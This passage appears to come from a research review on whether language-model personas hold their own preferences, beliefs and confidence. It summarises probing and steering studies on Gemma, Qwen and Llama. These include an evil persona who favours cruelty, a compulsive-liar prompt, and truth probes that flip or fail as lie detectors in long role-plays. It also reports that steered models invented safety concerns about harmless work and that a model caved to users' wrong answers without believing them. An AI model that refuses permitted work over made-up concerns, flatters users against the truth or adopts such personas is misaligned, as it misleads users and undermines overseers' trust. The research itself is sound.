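The refusals in the donation experiment suggest that something in a network persists across conversations, whether or not it counts as a preference. It is less clear whether the same thing influences the network's choices when it plays another character. The network may compute the Assistant's choice to defer and the bold surgeon's choice to diagnose in unrelated ways, or in the same way from different starting points. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the answers alone, but they might be able to by examining the activations.

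Suppose that researchers find a direction w in a network's activations that goes with how much the Assistant likes a task. If h_c(x) stands for the activations when the network reads task x in context c, the task's score is

s_c(x) = w · h_c(x)

The researchers then prompt the network to play an evil character and calculate the scores again with the same w. If a single agent with its own tastes is behind every character, part of each score should stay the same whichever character is speaking. If each character has separate machinery, the new scores should not help predict what the evil character chooses. A third possibility is that the same direction predicts both characters' choices, but a given task scores high for one and low for the other. The characters would then share machinery without sharing preferences.

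This third result would not fit any of the views neatly. A defender of the network view could point to the common mechanism, and a defender of the persona view to the different scores. But the result is roughly what one would expect from the persona selection model. A network that continues stories has to track what both Linda and David want, and learning a separate representation of wanting for each of them would be wasteful. Marks and colleagues report that networks reuse representations in this way for character traits. For example, features for secrecy and sarcasm respond to people with those traits in ordinary documents, and adding the same features to the activations makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic. They call such reuse common, but a trait such as sarcasm is not a ranking of outcomes, so the finding may not extend to preferences.

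### Predicting choices from activations

Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared representation of preference in Gemma-3-27B and a larger open model, Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They then fitted a utility scale to each model's choices between pairs of tasks, as in their check on the "helpful assistant" prompt.

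Next, they recorded the activations while the model read each task on its own, at the token that marks the end of the user's message. A linear probe converted the activations into a predicted utility:

û(x) = w · h(x) + b

They fitted w and b on 5,000 tasks and tested them on the other 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. The predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left one of 14 topics out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

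A probe can be this accurate without detecting a preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, says that Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction. A direction that only represented whether a task is a maths problem would therefore predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues call such a representation descriptive, like representing ice cream as cold, as opposed to evaluative, like representing it as good.

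To test how well a description of the task alone could predict preferences, they fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a text's content as a list of numbers. This probe was less accurate for both models, and it fell further behind on unfamiliar topics. But a chat model's activations may simply describe tasks in more useful detail than an encoder's output does. A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested controlling for this by using one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If the probe relies only on a good description of the task, it should predict the other model's preferences about as well as the model's own.

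Changing the preferences while keeping the tasks fixed is more informative. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the model's choices among tasks about cheese changed, and the probe's scores changed with them. Across several subjects, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. The researchers also wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which said that the character was either fascinated by a subject or disliked it. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The score difference was largest for the task on that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

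The task was the same each time, so a fixed description of it can't explain these changes. Gilg and colleagues concluded that the direction is evaluative, based on these changes and the finding that the same probe separates true statements from false ones.

### From the Assistant to an evil character

To test whether personas share one representation of preference, the researchers used Gemma and six other characters: a mathematician, a strategist obsessed with power, a contrarian, a slacker, a version of Aura, and an evil character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They measured each character's utilities separately, then applied the probe they had trained on the Assistant to the activations under each persona prompt.

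Damien Kross is the hardest case, because his utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. Suppose that the probe could only ever predict what the Assistant likes. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities, so if its errors are unrelated to what Damien Kross wants, their correlation with his utilities should be about

0.867 × (−0.146) ≈ −0.13

The actual correlation was +0.243. The activations under the evil prompt must therefore contain some information about his preferences, in a form that a probe trained on the Assistant can use. This is why the researchers compare the probe's correlation with the correlation between the two sets of utilities, not with zero. Predicting the mathematician's choices would be less impressive if the mathematician and the Assistant liked the same tasks.

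A correlation of 0.243 is still very weak. The probe's predictions account for about 6% of the variation in the utilities of the evil character, Damien Kross, compared with 75% for the Assistant's. If the utilities and predictions follow bell curves, the probe would put two tasks in the right order about 58% of the time for Damien Kross and 83% for the Assistant, where guessing would give 50%. So the test shows that the two personas share something, but the Assistant's probe fails to capture most of what Damien Kross prefers.

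The result also seems sensitive to the details of the experiment. The earlier report tested Damien Kross on Gemma with an Assistant-trained probe from a neighbouring layer and a slightly different token, and found a correlation of −0.16. A probe trained on another villain, who liked chaos and manipulation, predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of 0.68. Kross's preferences could therefore be predicted with a probe trained on another character, even though the Assistant's probe predicted them poorly.

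Gilg and colleagues repeated the test for every pairing of the seven characters, training a probe on one and using it to predict another. In all 42 cases the correlation was positive and higher than the correlation between the two characters' utilities, and it averaged about 0.44. Transfer often worked better in one direction than the other. The contrarian's probe was the best at predicting other characters, even though it was the worst at predicting its own.

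With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, training the probe on four characters instead of one raised the average correlation for a character left out of the training from 0.49 to 0.71. A probe trained only on the mathematician can succeed partly by detecting maths. If the training data also include a slacker who avoids long proofs, detecting maths is less useful, and the probe has to rely more on whatever indicates liking in both characters. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) makes the general point that a probe may fail on new data because it learned correlations peculiar to its training set, even though the network represents the relevant quantity. The weak result for Damien Kross may therefore understate how much is shared. Some of the improvement could also arise because a larger group of characters is more likely to include one who resembles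 the character being tested.

The probes point in quite different directions. The cosine similarity between two of them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.09. This does not necessarily mean that the representations are separate. If two numbers in the activations are always equal, a probe that uses only the first can make the same predictions as one that uses only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular. Gilg and colleagues therefore give more weight to the predictions than to the angles.

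### Harmful and harmless requests

The researchers also tested how the probe scores the same content under different personas. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and calculated the probe's score at the end of the response. On average, harmful conversations scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones under the Assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the evil prompt.

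With a probe fitted to the text encoder's summary of the same conversations, the gap shrank from −3.23 under the Assistant to −1.01 under the evil prompt but did not reverse. The encoder also had the persona prompt, so the wording of the conversation doesn't seem to be enough to produce the reversal. Changing the character doesn't always produce it either. Under Aura the gap shrank, but harmful conversations still scored lower.

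However, the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, the evil prompt narrowed Gemma's gap without reversing it. In Qwen, the prompt only narrowed the gap, at both points. The encoder also compares better with the preference probe than the reversal suggests, because it separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the probe did at the end of the request.

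### Steering other characters with the Assistant's direction

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's direction influences choices or only predicts them, by steering Gemma while it chose between two tasks. They added the direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it for the other, at strengths of up to 6% of the activations' average size. The Assistant chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest steering against it, and about 99% of the time under the strongest steering towards it. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

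The same direction worked for all six characters the researchers steered. On average, their probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95, and even the least responsive character changed by 0.81. Pushing only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but the change is so large that a different limit would hardly alter the conclusion. In the earlier report, steering changed choices by only about 17 percentage points, probably because the push was weaker and applied at a later layer.

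Steering affected what the characters wrote in different ways. The researchers asked Gemma open questions about itself, and a language model rated how evil the answers were. Steering in the positive direction raised the rating from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil prompt, but left the Assistant's near 1, the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to strengthen whatever the active character values, since a direction that stood for cruelty should have made the Assistant crueller too. This is what one would expect if the characters share machinery but use it differently.

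It is tempting to conclude that this direction is where the network makes its choices. The researchers checked by removing it. If w has length 1, the rule is

h ← h − (w · h)w

This sets the activations' position along w to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Gemma then made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when the researchers removed the direction at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction disturbed the choices more. So steering strongly along the direction can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma hardly depends on the direction to make them.

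Gilg and colleagues suggest that the network spreads the choice over many directions, and that removing one direction among 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. Their finding from a second probe supports the idea that the information is spread out. After they removed the first direction and fitted a new probe to what remained, the new direction predicted the preferences of various characters almost as well (a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.58), although only the first direction still worked on unfamiliar topics.

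Replacing all the activations at one token had a much larger effect. The researchers presented the same pair of tasks in reverse order and copied the activations from the end of that message into the original conversation. Gemma's choice flipped in 57% of cases. This suggests that the network often selects a task before it writes the first word of its answer, but that a position along one direction does not fully represent the choice.

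### Looking for a taste that every character has

If there is an agent behind the characters, its preferences might shift the probe's predictions in the same way for every character. In one version of this idea, that agent is the Assistant, and a probe succeeds on the slacker or the strategist because it detects the Assistant's remaining influence.

Gilg and colleagues tested this with the 30 pairings that left the Assistant out, in which a probe was trained on one character, such as the mathematician, and applied to another, such as the slacker. The probes' predictions resembled the utilities of the training character more than those of the character being predicted. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.674 with the training character's utilities, 0.43 with the predicted character's and 0.375 with the Assistant's.

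This considerably limits the claim that the machinery is shared. It also fits poorly with a constant pull towards the Assistant, because the bias changes with the character used to train the probe. A simpler explanation is that each probe combines a signal that follows the active character's preferences with descriptions, such as "this is a maths problem", that happened to correlate with high utility for the training character.

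The researchers then controlled for both characters in each pairing and tested whose utilities the remaining part of the predictions most resembled. The mathematician's were the closest match, followed by the Assistant's, which were about level with Aura's and the strategist's. If every character were the Assistant playing a role, the Assistant's utilities should have been clearly the closest. The researchers conclude that there is no clear attractor, meaning a set of preferences towards which all the characters lean.

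The test could miss a hidden agent whose tastes are unlike those of all seven characters. To look for one, researchers could remove the part of each task's scores that the active character's utilities explain, average the remainder over many characters, and see whether that average predicts a new character's close decisions. A positive result could have another explanation, since clearly worded tasks might appeal slightly to every character. An agent with strange aims might also have no preferences about maths problems and short stories. The absence of an attractor is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden Assistant than against hidden agents in general.

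### Weaker results in a larger model

Most of the evidence for a shared representation comes from Gemma with persona prompts. Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen on 1,485 examples to be a sadist, so that the character was in the weights rather than in a prompt. After training, the model chose the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs and lost almost none of its general ability.

The Assistant's probe failed on the sadist. On 1,207 tasks, its predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the predictions of a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. Each probe worked well on its own character (0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist), so both characters' preferences were readable, but with different directions.

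This may mean that training gave the sadist some mechanisms of its own. Alternatively, the probes may have failed because each learned descriptions that went with only one character's preferences. The low scores also don't quite rule out a shared representation. If the sadist's utilities correlated at −0.5 with the Assistant's, a probe that scored −0.10 would have picked up some of the change in preferences, though it would be useless for prediction.

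A probe can still transfer when a character is trained into the weights. The researchers also tested versions of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained to play characters, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic ones. For all eleven characters, predictions from the ordinary chat model's probe correlated more strongly with the character's utilities than the ordinary model's own utilities did. One character hid malice behind helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's, but 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The researchers used the best of five layers for each character, which slightly inflates the probe's results, but the figures are still close to those for Damien Kross, who existed only in a prompt.

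Steering failed on Qwen as well. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, pushing along the preference direction changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen. Much stronger pushes didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its many specialised parts, and other researchers have found that steering with a single direction works less well on such networks, so the failure might be due to the method. But until someone finds a method that works, the evidence that a shared direction influences choices comes from one model.

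Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that a small network has to represent many characters' preferences in the same space, while a large one has room to keep them separate. If so, sharing would become less common as networks grow, and results from Gemma would be a poor guide to the strongest current models. Comparing the two models can't settle this because they differ in design as well as size.

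Gilg and colleagues have become more cautious in describing their results. In the abstract on the ICML conference's page, they describe the representation as "largely shared across personas", but in the abstract of the latest version they claim only that some preference information transfers between personas. The later wording fits the evidence better, given the 6% of variation for the evil character and the failure on the trained sadist.

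Some related evidence comes from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions such as desperation. The directions for the current speaker's emotions overlapped with those extracted from stories about other people, and steering along emotion directions changed the model's preferences. This suggests that Claude, too, uses some of the same machinery for the Assistant and for characters in stories.

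The overlap may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of directions could reflect the same vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the procedure with averages of static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. These averages reproduced much of the evidence that the directions represent emotion concepts, because a story about a desperate man contains words that often appear near "desperate". Word associations don't explain the effect of steering on preferences as easily, and Gilg and colleagues used a text encoder to check for the same problem in their own work.

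### Preference or obedience

The probe might measure how well a task complies with the prompt rather than how much a character prefers the task. The evil prompt tells the model to want cruelty, and the cheese prompt tells it to adore cheese. A direction that represented compliance would therefore change with these prompts just as a preference direction would, even if no character preferred anything.

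Gilg and colleagues reply that if the direction made the model more obedient to the evil prompt, increasing it on either task's words should lead Damien Kross to choose the harmful task. Instead, he chose whichever task they increased it on, including the harmless one.

This rules out general obedience as an explanation, but not a narrower version of it. The direction might mark each task with something like "the prompt calls for this one". Adding that mark to the harmless task would then lead the model to choose it, which is what happened. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions, or on how much a task stands out in its context.

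Their other answers count more against the narrower version. They trained the probe on the Assistant without any persona prompt, so nothing in the training rewarded it for detecting compliance with one. They call this an argument, not a result, because a representation of compliance could still correlate with what the Assistant likes. The Llama characters are better evidence, because the probe still transferred to those models even though they had no persona prompt to comply with.

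The researchers also used prompts that gave the model one reason to like a task and another to dislike it. For instance, they told the model that it loved maths and found cheese boring, then offered it a maths problem about cheese. Such a prompt doesn't specify which attitude matters more. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88, so the probe seems to track how the model resolves the conflict.

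Moving the evil prompt to an earlier message made little difference to steering, with choices still ranging from about 0.10 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt is still an instruction when it comes two messages earlier. Steering the Assistant strongly during open-ended requests made it uncooperative in both directions, which would not happen if steering simply moved it along a scale of obedience. In one direction it invented safety concerns about harmless work, and in the other it turned down work as beneath it.

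A sharper test would separate what a character wants from what it has to do. A prompt could describe an accountant who hates spreadsheets but whose manager has ordered her to finish one today. If the spreadsheet scored high, the direction would represent something like "the task to do next". If it scored low and the model still chose it, there would be better reason to say the direction represents a preference. This distinction may be harder to draw for the Assistant, because a helpful assistant is supposed to want to do what people ask.

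### What shared machinery implies about the bearer

The evidence from Gemma suggests that characters don't each have a separate mechanism for representing preferences. This is compatible with the view that the characters hold the preferences, because they could share a mechanism and still prefer different things, just as two cooks can use the same kitchen scales and have different tastes.

A direction that works in several contexts also gives some support to the weaker version of the network view, which says that the network has a rule assigning preferences to contexts. The direction would be a real component of that rule, so the rule would be more than a list of unrelated characters. But it is more natural to say that the direction represents what the current character values. If the scores along it were the network's own preferences, the network would come to favour cruelty whenever someone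 typed a paragraph about Damien Kross, and go back to disliking it in the next conversation.

Gilg and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about welfare. An entity seems to need broadly consistent preferences for things to go well or badly for it, and a persona is more likely to have them than a network that can play both the Assistant and Damien Kross. Beckmann and Butlin, who also worked on the probes, cite Register's similar argument that an entity without some coherence in its desires has no coherent interests to benefit or harm.

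The reversal on harmful requests bears on whether Damien Kross is a separate character or a part that the Assistant plays. An actor playing a murderer doesn't come to approve of murder, so if the Assistant were only acting, and the direction represented its real evaluations, harmful conversations should have kept their low scores. They no longer scored low in Gemma, at least by the end of the response, but they still did in Qwen, although the gap narrowed. Qwen's Assistant may therefore still have been present behind the role.

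But the direction might represent the values of whoever the network is portraying, even if the portrayal is shallow. The study of Claude found that the current speaker's emotions are represented separately from the other speaker's, and Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Aura suggested that a network uses the Assistant Axis to represent the user while the user is typing. If preferences work the same way, scores at the end of a request could partly reflect the user's preferences, and scores at the end of a response could partly reflect those of the character who has just spoken. That would explain why Gemma's ratings reversed only at the end of the response. It would also mean that a score from a single token can mix the user's preferences with the character's.

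## Whether beliefs and confidence change with the persona

A prompt can give a character any desire. Damien Kross wants cruelty because a paragraph of text says he does, and another paragraph could change that. Prompts have less control over what a character knows. A prompt can make the bold surgeon as confident as the user likes, but she cannot know anything about hearts that the network did not learn in training or find in the patient's record. A character can know less than the network, as a doctor from 1850 would. It can also hold false beliefs, because the training text includes many people who hold them. But if every character draws on the same information, we would expect them to agree about most ordinary facts, even when they want opposite things.

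### A believer and a liar

Suppose someone asks a network to play a woman who sincerely thinks the Earth is flat and, in a new conversation, a man who knows it is round but lies about it. Both characters say the Earth is flat, but within the portrayal only the woman believes it. So what a character asserts can differ from what the character believes, and either can differ from the information the network encodes, meaning information in its weights or activations that it can use in some context.

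| Character | Asserts | Believes, within the portrayal | Network encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | Round | Round | Round |
| Sincere flat-earther | Flat | Flat | Round |
| Liar | Flat | Round | Round |

Other questions might distinguish the flat-earther from the liar, although asking about the Earth again will not. If the user asks for the capital of France, the flat-earther will say Paris and a habitual liar will name another city. A story could also show the liar at home, teaching his own children that the Earth is round. As with Linda and David, the network has to keep track of what each character thinks as well as what each one says, so it could represent a character's beliefs separately from the character's words. A researcher who finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones still has to work out which column of the table it belongs to.

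### When a conversation reverses true and false

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation leads the network to play a role. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in which Gilg and colleagues studied preferences. They collected yes-or-no questions with settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. For each question, they supplied both answers and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Supplying the answers let them see how the network represents even answers it would never have given.

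They summarised the separation as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer as the truer one.

Such a probe can easily mislead. When Gemma was told in a prompt that it was opposite day and given two examples, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. Playing a children's game does not change what someone believes, so the probe had apparently found the answer that was appropriate to give, which in most conversations is also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with examples from the game, so that the new direction had to mark the true answer whether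 the model was asserting or denying it.

They then replayed two long conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same, and Gemma still answered 95.0% of those questions correctly after either conversation. On questions about the conversation's topic, the margin became negative, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% for consciousness and from 77.8% to 0% for chakras. The chakra result is clearer because, on the consciousness questions, the researchers treat denying felt experience as the factual answer, which some people would dispute. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script.

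The refitted direction seems to track what the current character believes rather than what it asserts. The researchers chose it to withstand opposite day, and someone playing opposite day still knows the truth. A character who claims to be a god and lectures on chakras presumably believes the lecture, but would still know that sound cannot cross a vacuum.

Other experiments in the same study fit this interpretation. In a script where two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The margin barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model appeared to have written at the user's request. This is expected if the current character is an author who doesn't believe the story. A story in which a language model that shares Gemma's name becomes conscious moved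 the margin somewhat more.

The change was also partly reversible. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user said that this had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially back towards the right answers but did not become positive.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role, and that its knowledge or "beliefs" have not fundamentally changed. The speed of the swings supports this conclusion about the network. But a network that plays a believer has to portray someone with beliefs, so the same evidence is also compatible with the view that personas have beliefs.

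The researchers tested only a few conversations. They recorded the activations after the answer was already in place, so the experiments cannot show that the network uses those activations to choose an answer. A probe fitted to general facts may also become unreliable in an unusual conversation. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, which may just be worse at following long conversations.

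A separate steering test shows that a direction's influence can change along with its apparent meaning. The researchers found a direction, at the token before the answer, that made Gemma answer "yes" more often with no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, steering in the same direction made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. A lie detector tested only in short conversations could therefore fail without warning in some long ones.

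### Why a liar's scores flip

A direction can also flip because the character wants something different. Gilg and colleagues had fitted a probe to choices between tasks, and they applied it to about 500 true and 500 false common-sense claims. They kept only claims that both Gemma and Qwen had judged correctly all three times, so ignorance could not explain the scores. In one version the user asked the model to say the claim, and in another the claim appeared as the model's own answer.

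The researchers measured the separation between true and false claims as

d = (mean score of true claims − mean score of false claims) / standard deviation

With no persona prompt, d was about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When Gemma was told in a prompt that it was a compulsive liar, its d fell to −1.84. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true claim outscored a randomly chosen false one in Gemma about 91% of the time with no persona prompt and about 10% of the time with the liar prompt.

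The liar's prompt includes the phrase "accuracy disgusts you", so a probe for what the character favours should flip. To produce a near mirror image, the network still has to sort true claims from false ones almost as well as before. If it could no longer do so, the two sets of scores would overlap and d would be close to zero. The same reasoning applies to opposite day, when Gemma answered only 11.8% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

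Consistent errors don't always show that the network represents the correct answers. To play a liar who contradicts hundreds of unrelated facts, the network needs the truth about each one, but to play a guru who gets every question about chakras wrong, it may need only the doctrine. It could have learned that doctrine from people who believe it, without comparing each claim with the facts.

Some results also limit what can be concluded from the liar's scores. A probe fitted to a text encoder's summary of the same material reversed too when the prompt said to lie, so the reversal does not depend on how Gemma in particular represents its preferences. The effect was smaller in Qwen. Under Aura, who has no special reason to lie, true claims still scored higher in Gemma, although the gap narrowed.

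A better test would compare the liar with the sincere flat-earther. A preference probe should score "The Earth is flat" highly for both, because the liar likes saying false things and the flat-earther likes saying what she believes is true. A direction that tracks a character's beliefs should score the sentence low for the liar and high for the flat-earther. If a direction scored it low for both, it would more likely reflect what the network encodes regardless of who is speaking.

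### Whether confidence belongs to the character

The surgeon's 90% is harder to interpret than a yes-or-no belief, because a model can write a higher number without being more confident. One way to test the number is to see whether the model acts on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, giving GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. They measured confidence in two ways. One was the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. The other was a rating the model gave after seeing its own answer. They then asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain.

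GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It abstained more often when its token probability had been lower, and about half the time when that probability was about 77%. Token probability predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The token probability and the rating were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), yet each helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

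To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule for acting on it. This split is less informative than it looks because their measure of the change in confidence included the probability of the token for abstaining. Gemma always produced its most probable token, so lowering that probability is almost the same as abstaining less. Confidence measured before abstaining was an option predicted abstention, which is stronger evidence.

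All of this describes the Assistant, since the researchers didn't ask for any other persona. With another persona, a change in abstention would be ambiguous. The researchers model abstention as

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the model's confidence, T is the threshold it applies, and τ determines how gradual the change is around the threshold. For GPT-4o, T was about 77 and τ about 20. With a confidence of 70, the chance of abstaining is therefore about 59%. A persona that raised confidence to 90 would lower this to 34%, but so would a persona that left confidence at 70 and lowered the threshold to 57. As with the choice to treat or not, researchers would need a separate measure of confidence, taken under the persona prompt, to tell the two apart.

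*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave models different personalities and measured their confidence in judgements of relevance. Most of the larger models tended to be overconfident, while Llama-3-8B often lacked confidence even when it was right. The effect of a personality on over- or underconfidence differed between models. These results do not justify saying that personas have their own degrees of belief, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion and a change in confidence could reflect how a character talks instead of how sure it is.

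### Four measures in one conversation

Researchers who vary the persona must also choose how to measure confidence, and the result can depend on that choice. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, sent a second message after each answer, and compared four measures before and after that message. The first is the confidence the model states. The second is likelihood, the typical probability of the tokens in the answer. The third is a linear probe, which Tran fitted to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged. The fourth is self-evaluation, the probability of "true" when the model classifies its own answer as true or false. The table shows the average change in each measure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

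| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer was wrong and offers a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says the answer was wrong and offers the correct one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only asked again, the model's stated confidence fell while the likelihood of its answer rose. Tran links the fall to the number of turns and the rise to how fluently the model repeats itself. If this is right, neither change reflects a new opinion about the answer. The probe's score rose even for wrong answers that the model kept, so it seems to have tracked the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer was true.

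The self-evaluations show a difference between what the model asserted and something like its beliefs. The user talked the model out of 30 correct answers by insisting on wrong ones. In those cases, the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave being true fell by about 0.85 after it switched. It had adopted the user's answer without rating it as true. In this it was more like the liar than the flat-earther, or like someone who agrees in order to end an argument.

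The measures also give different results for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. After the user insisted on a wrong answer, the average calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood. A study that used only one measure could therefore report that a persona improves or worsens calibration, depending on the measure. Stated confidence also remained about 0.3 below accuracy, so even the apparent improvement is misleading.

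Tran varied what the user said, not the persona, and most of the analysis was exploratory. The exact pattern is also specific to one small model. For example, stated confidence rose in Phi-4 where it fell in Qwen. The measures still disagreed in the other models Tran examined, but not always in the same way.

Finding no difference between personas could be misleading too. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave similar results when only the wording of the prompt changed, but they barely distinguished between answers with different meanings. In a simulation, a method based only on the question's difficulty, not the answer, was almost perfectly calibrated. Such a method might give the Assistant and the surgeon the same confidence only because they had answered the same question.

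### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something inside a network a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where one would expect the network to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
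- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the network relies on it, in the way that one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

No single condition is enough. For example, researchers who relied on accuracy alone had found probes that were right over 80% of the time on common facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", and the probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

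Whether the chakras result meets these conditions depends on whose beliefs the direction is supposed to represent. If it represents what the network takes to be true, then after the conversation researchers have to read it one way for questions about vacuums and the opposite way for questions about chakras. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two ways of reading, so the representation fails the uniformity condition. But if the direction represents what the current character believes, researchers can read it the same way throughout. The character is wrong about chakras, but the accuracy condition allows for this because it doesn't require true beliefs on every subject.

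It is still reasonable to attribute the encoded information to the network. Honest answers and convincing lies both depend on the facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model would also deceive better with more true beliefs. The information can therefore meet the condition of use whichever character is speaking. The condition of uniformity is harder to meet. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found different directions for closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative sentences about cities, even without any change of role. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods could restore uniformity. If researchers could predict from a conversation when a direction will flip, they might be able to read the same facts from the network in every role.

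The Assistant comes closest to meeting all four conditions. In short conversations, it answers general questions accurately, one direction works for a range of these questions, and its confidence predicts when it will abstain. It does less well on degrees of belief. Coherence requires similar results when researchers measure the same attitude in slightly different ways, but the model's ratings and token probabilities are only loosely related. The 70% in the opening case might therefore be only one of several figures that could count as the Assistant's confidence.

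A prompted persona can have coherent beliefs that are not accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their requirements for belief because true beliefs would help explain why language models perform so well. But a model portrays a flat-earther well when the character is wrong in the way that flat-earthers are. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, but rejected this partly because reasonableness is harder to test. For personas, it might be better to require beliefs that are reasonable given the character's supposed experience, rather than the network's training.

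The evidence that a persona has beliefs is weakest on use, meaning whether a representation affects what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test in which a model has to choose what to take out in the rain. Researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. They could test the surgeon in the same way, by shifting the representation of the patient's illness towards false and seeing whether she stops diagnosing it. The chakras experiment cannot show whether the self-proclaimed god's answer depended on such a representation, because the activations came from a point after the answer.

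The four conditions apply to a representation at one time, so they are less useful for judging whether the virtual instance, which lasts for a whole conversation, has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also have to be stable over time. If stability is required, the instance that argued both sides about consciousness would hardly count as having a belief on the question, although each of the two debaters might.

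The view that nobody holds these beliefs is hardest to defend for beliefs about ordinary facts, which hardly changed over two long role-plays. It is easier to defend for the surgeon's 90% confidence. If the persona prompt raised only the stated number and did not change the token probabilities, the self-evaluations or the willingness to answer, it would have changed what the character says without giving her a different belief.

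## What each view implies for reading an identification result

If the bold surgeon's 90% affects only what she says, a researcher should not use it to explain her decisions. The Assistant's 70% needs the same scrutiny. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues devised a test of whether reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind a set of decisions. The test requires only the reports, decisions and true outcomes, so the researcher doesn't have to know how much the decision-maker minds each kind of mistake.

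### When a report could explain the decisions

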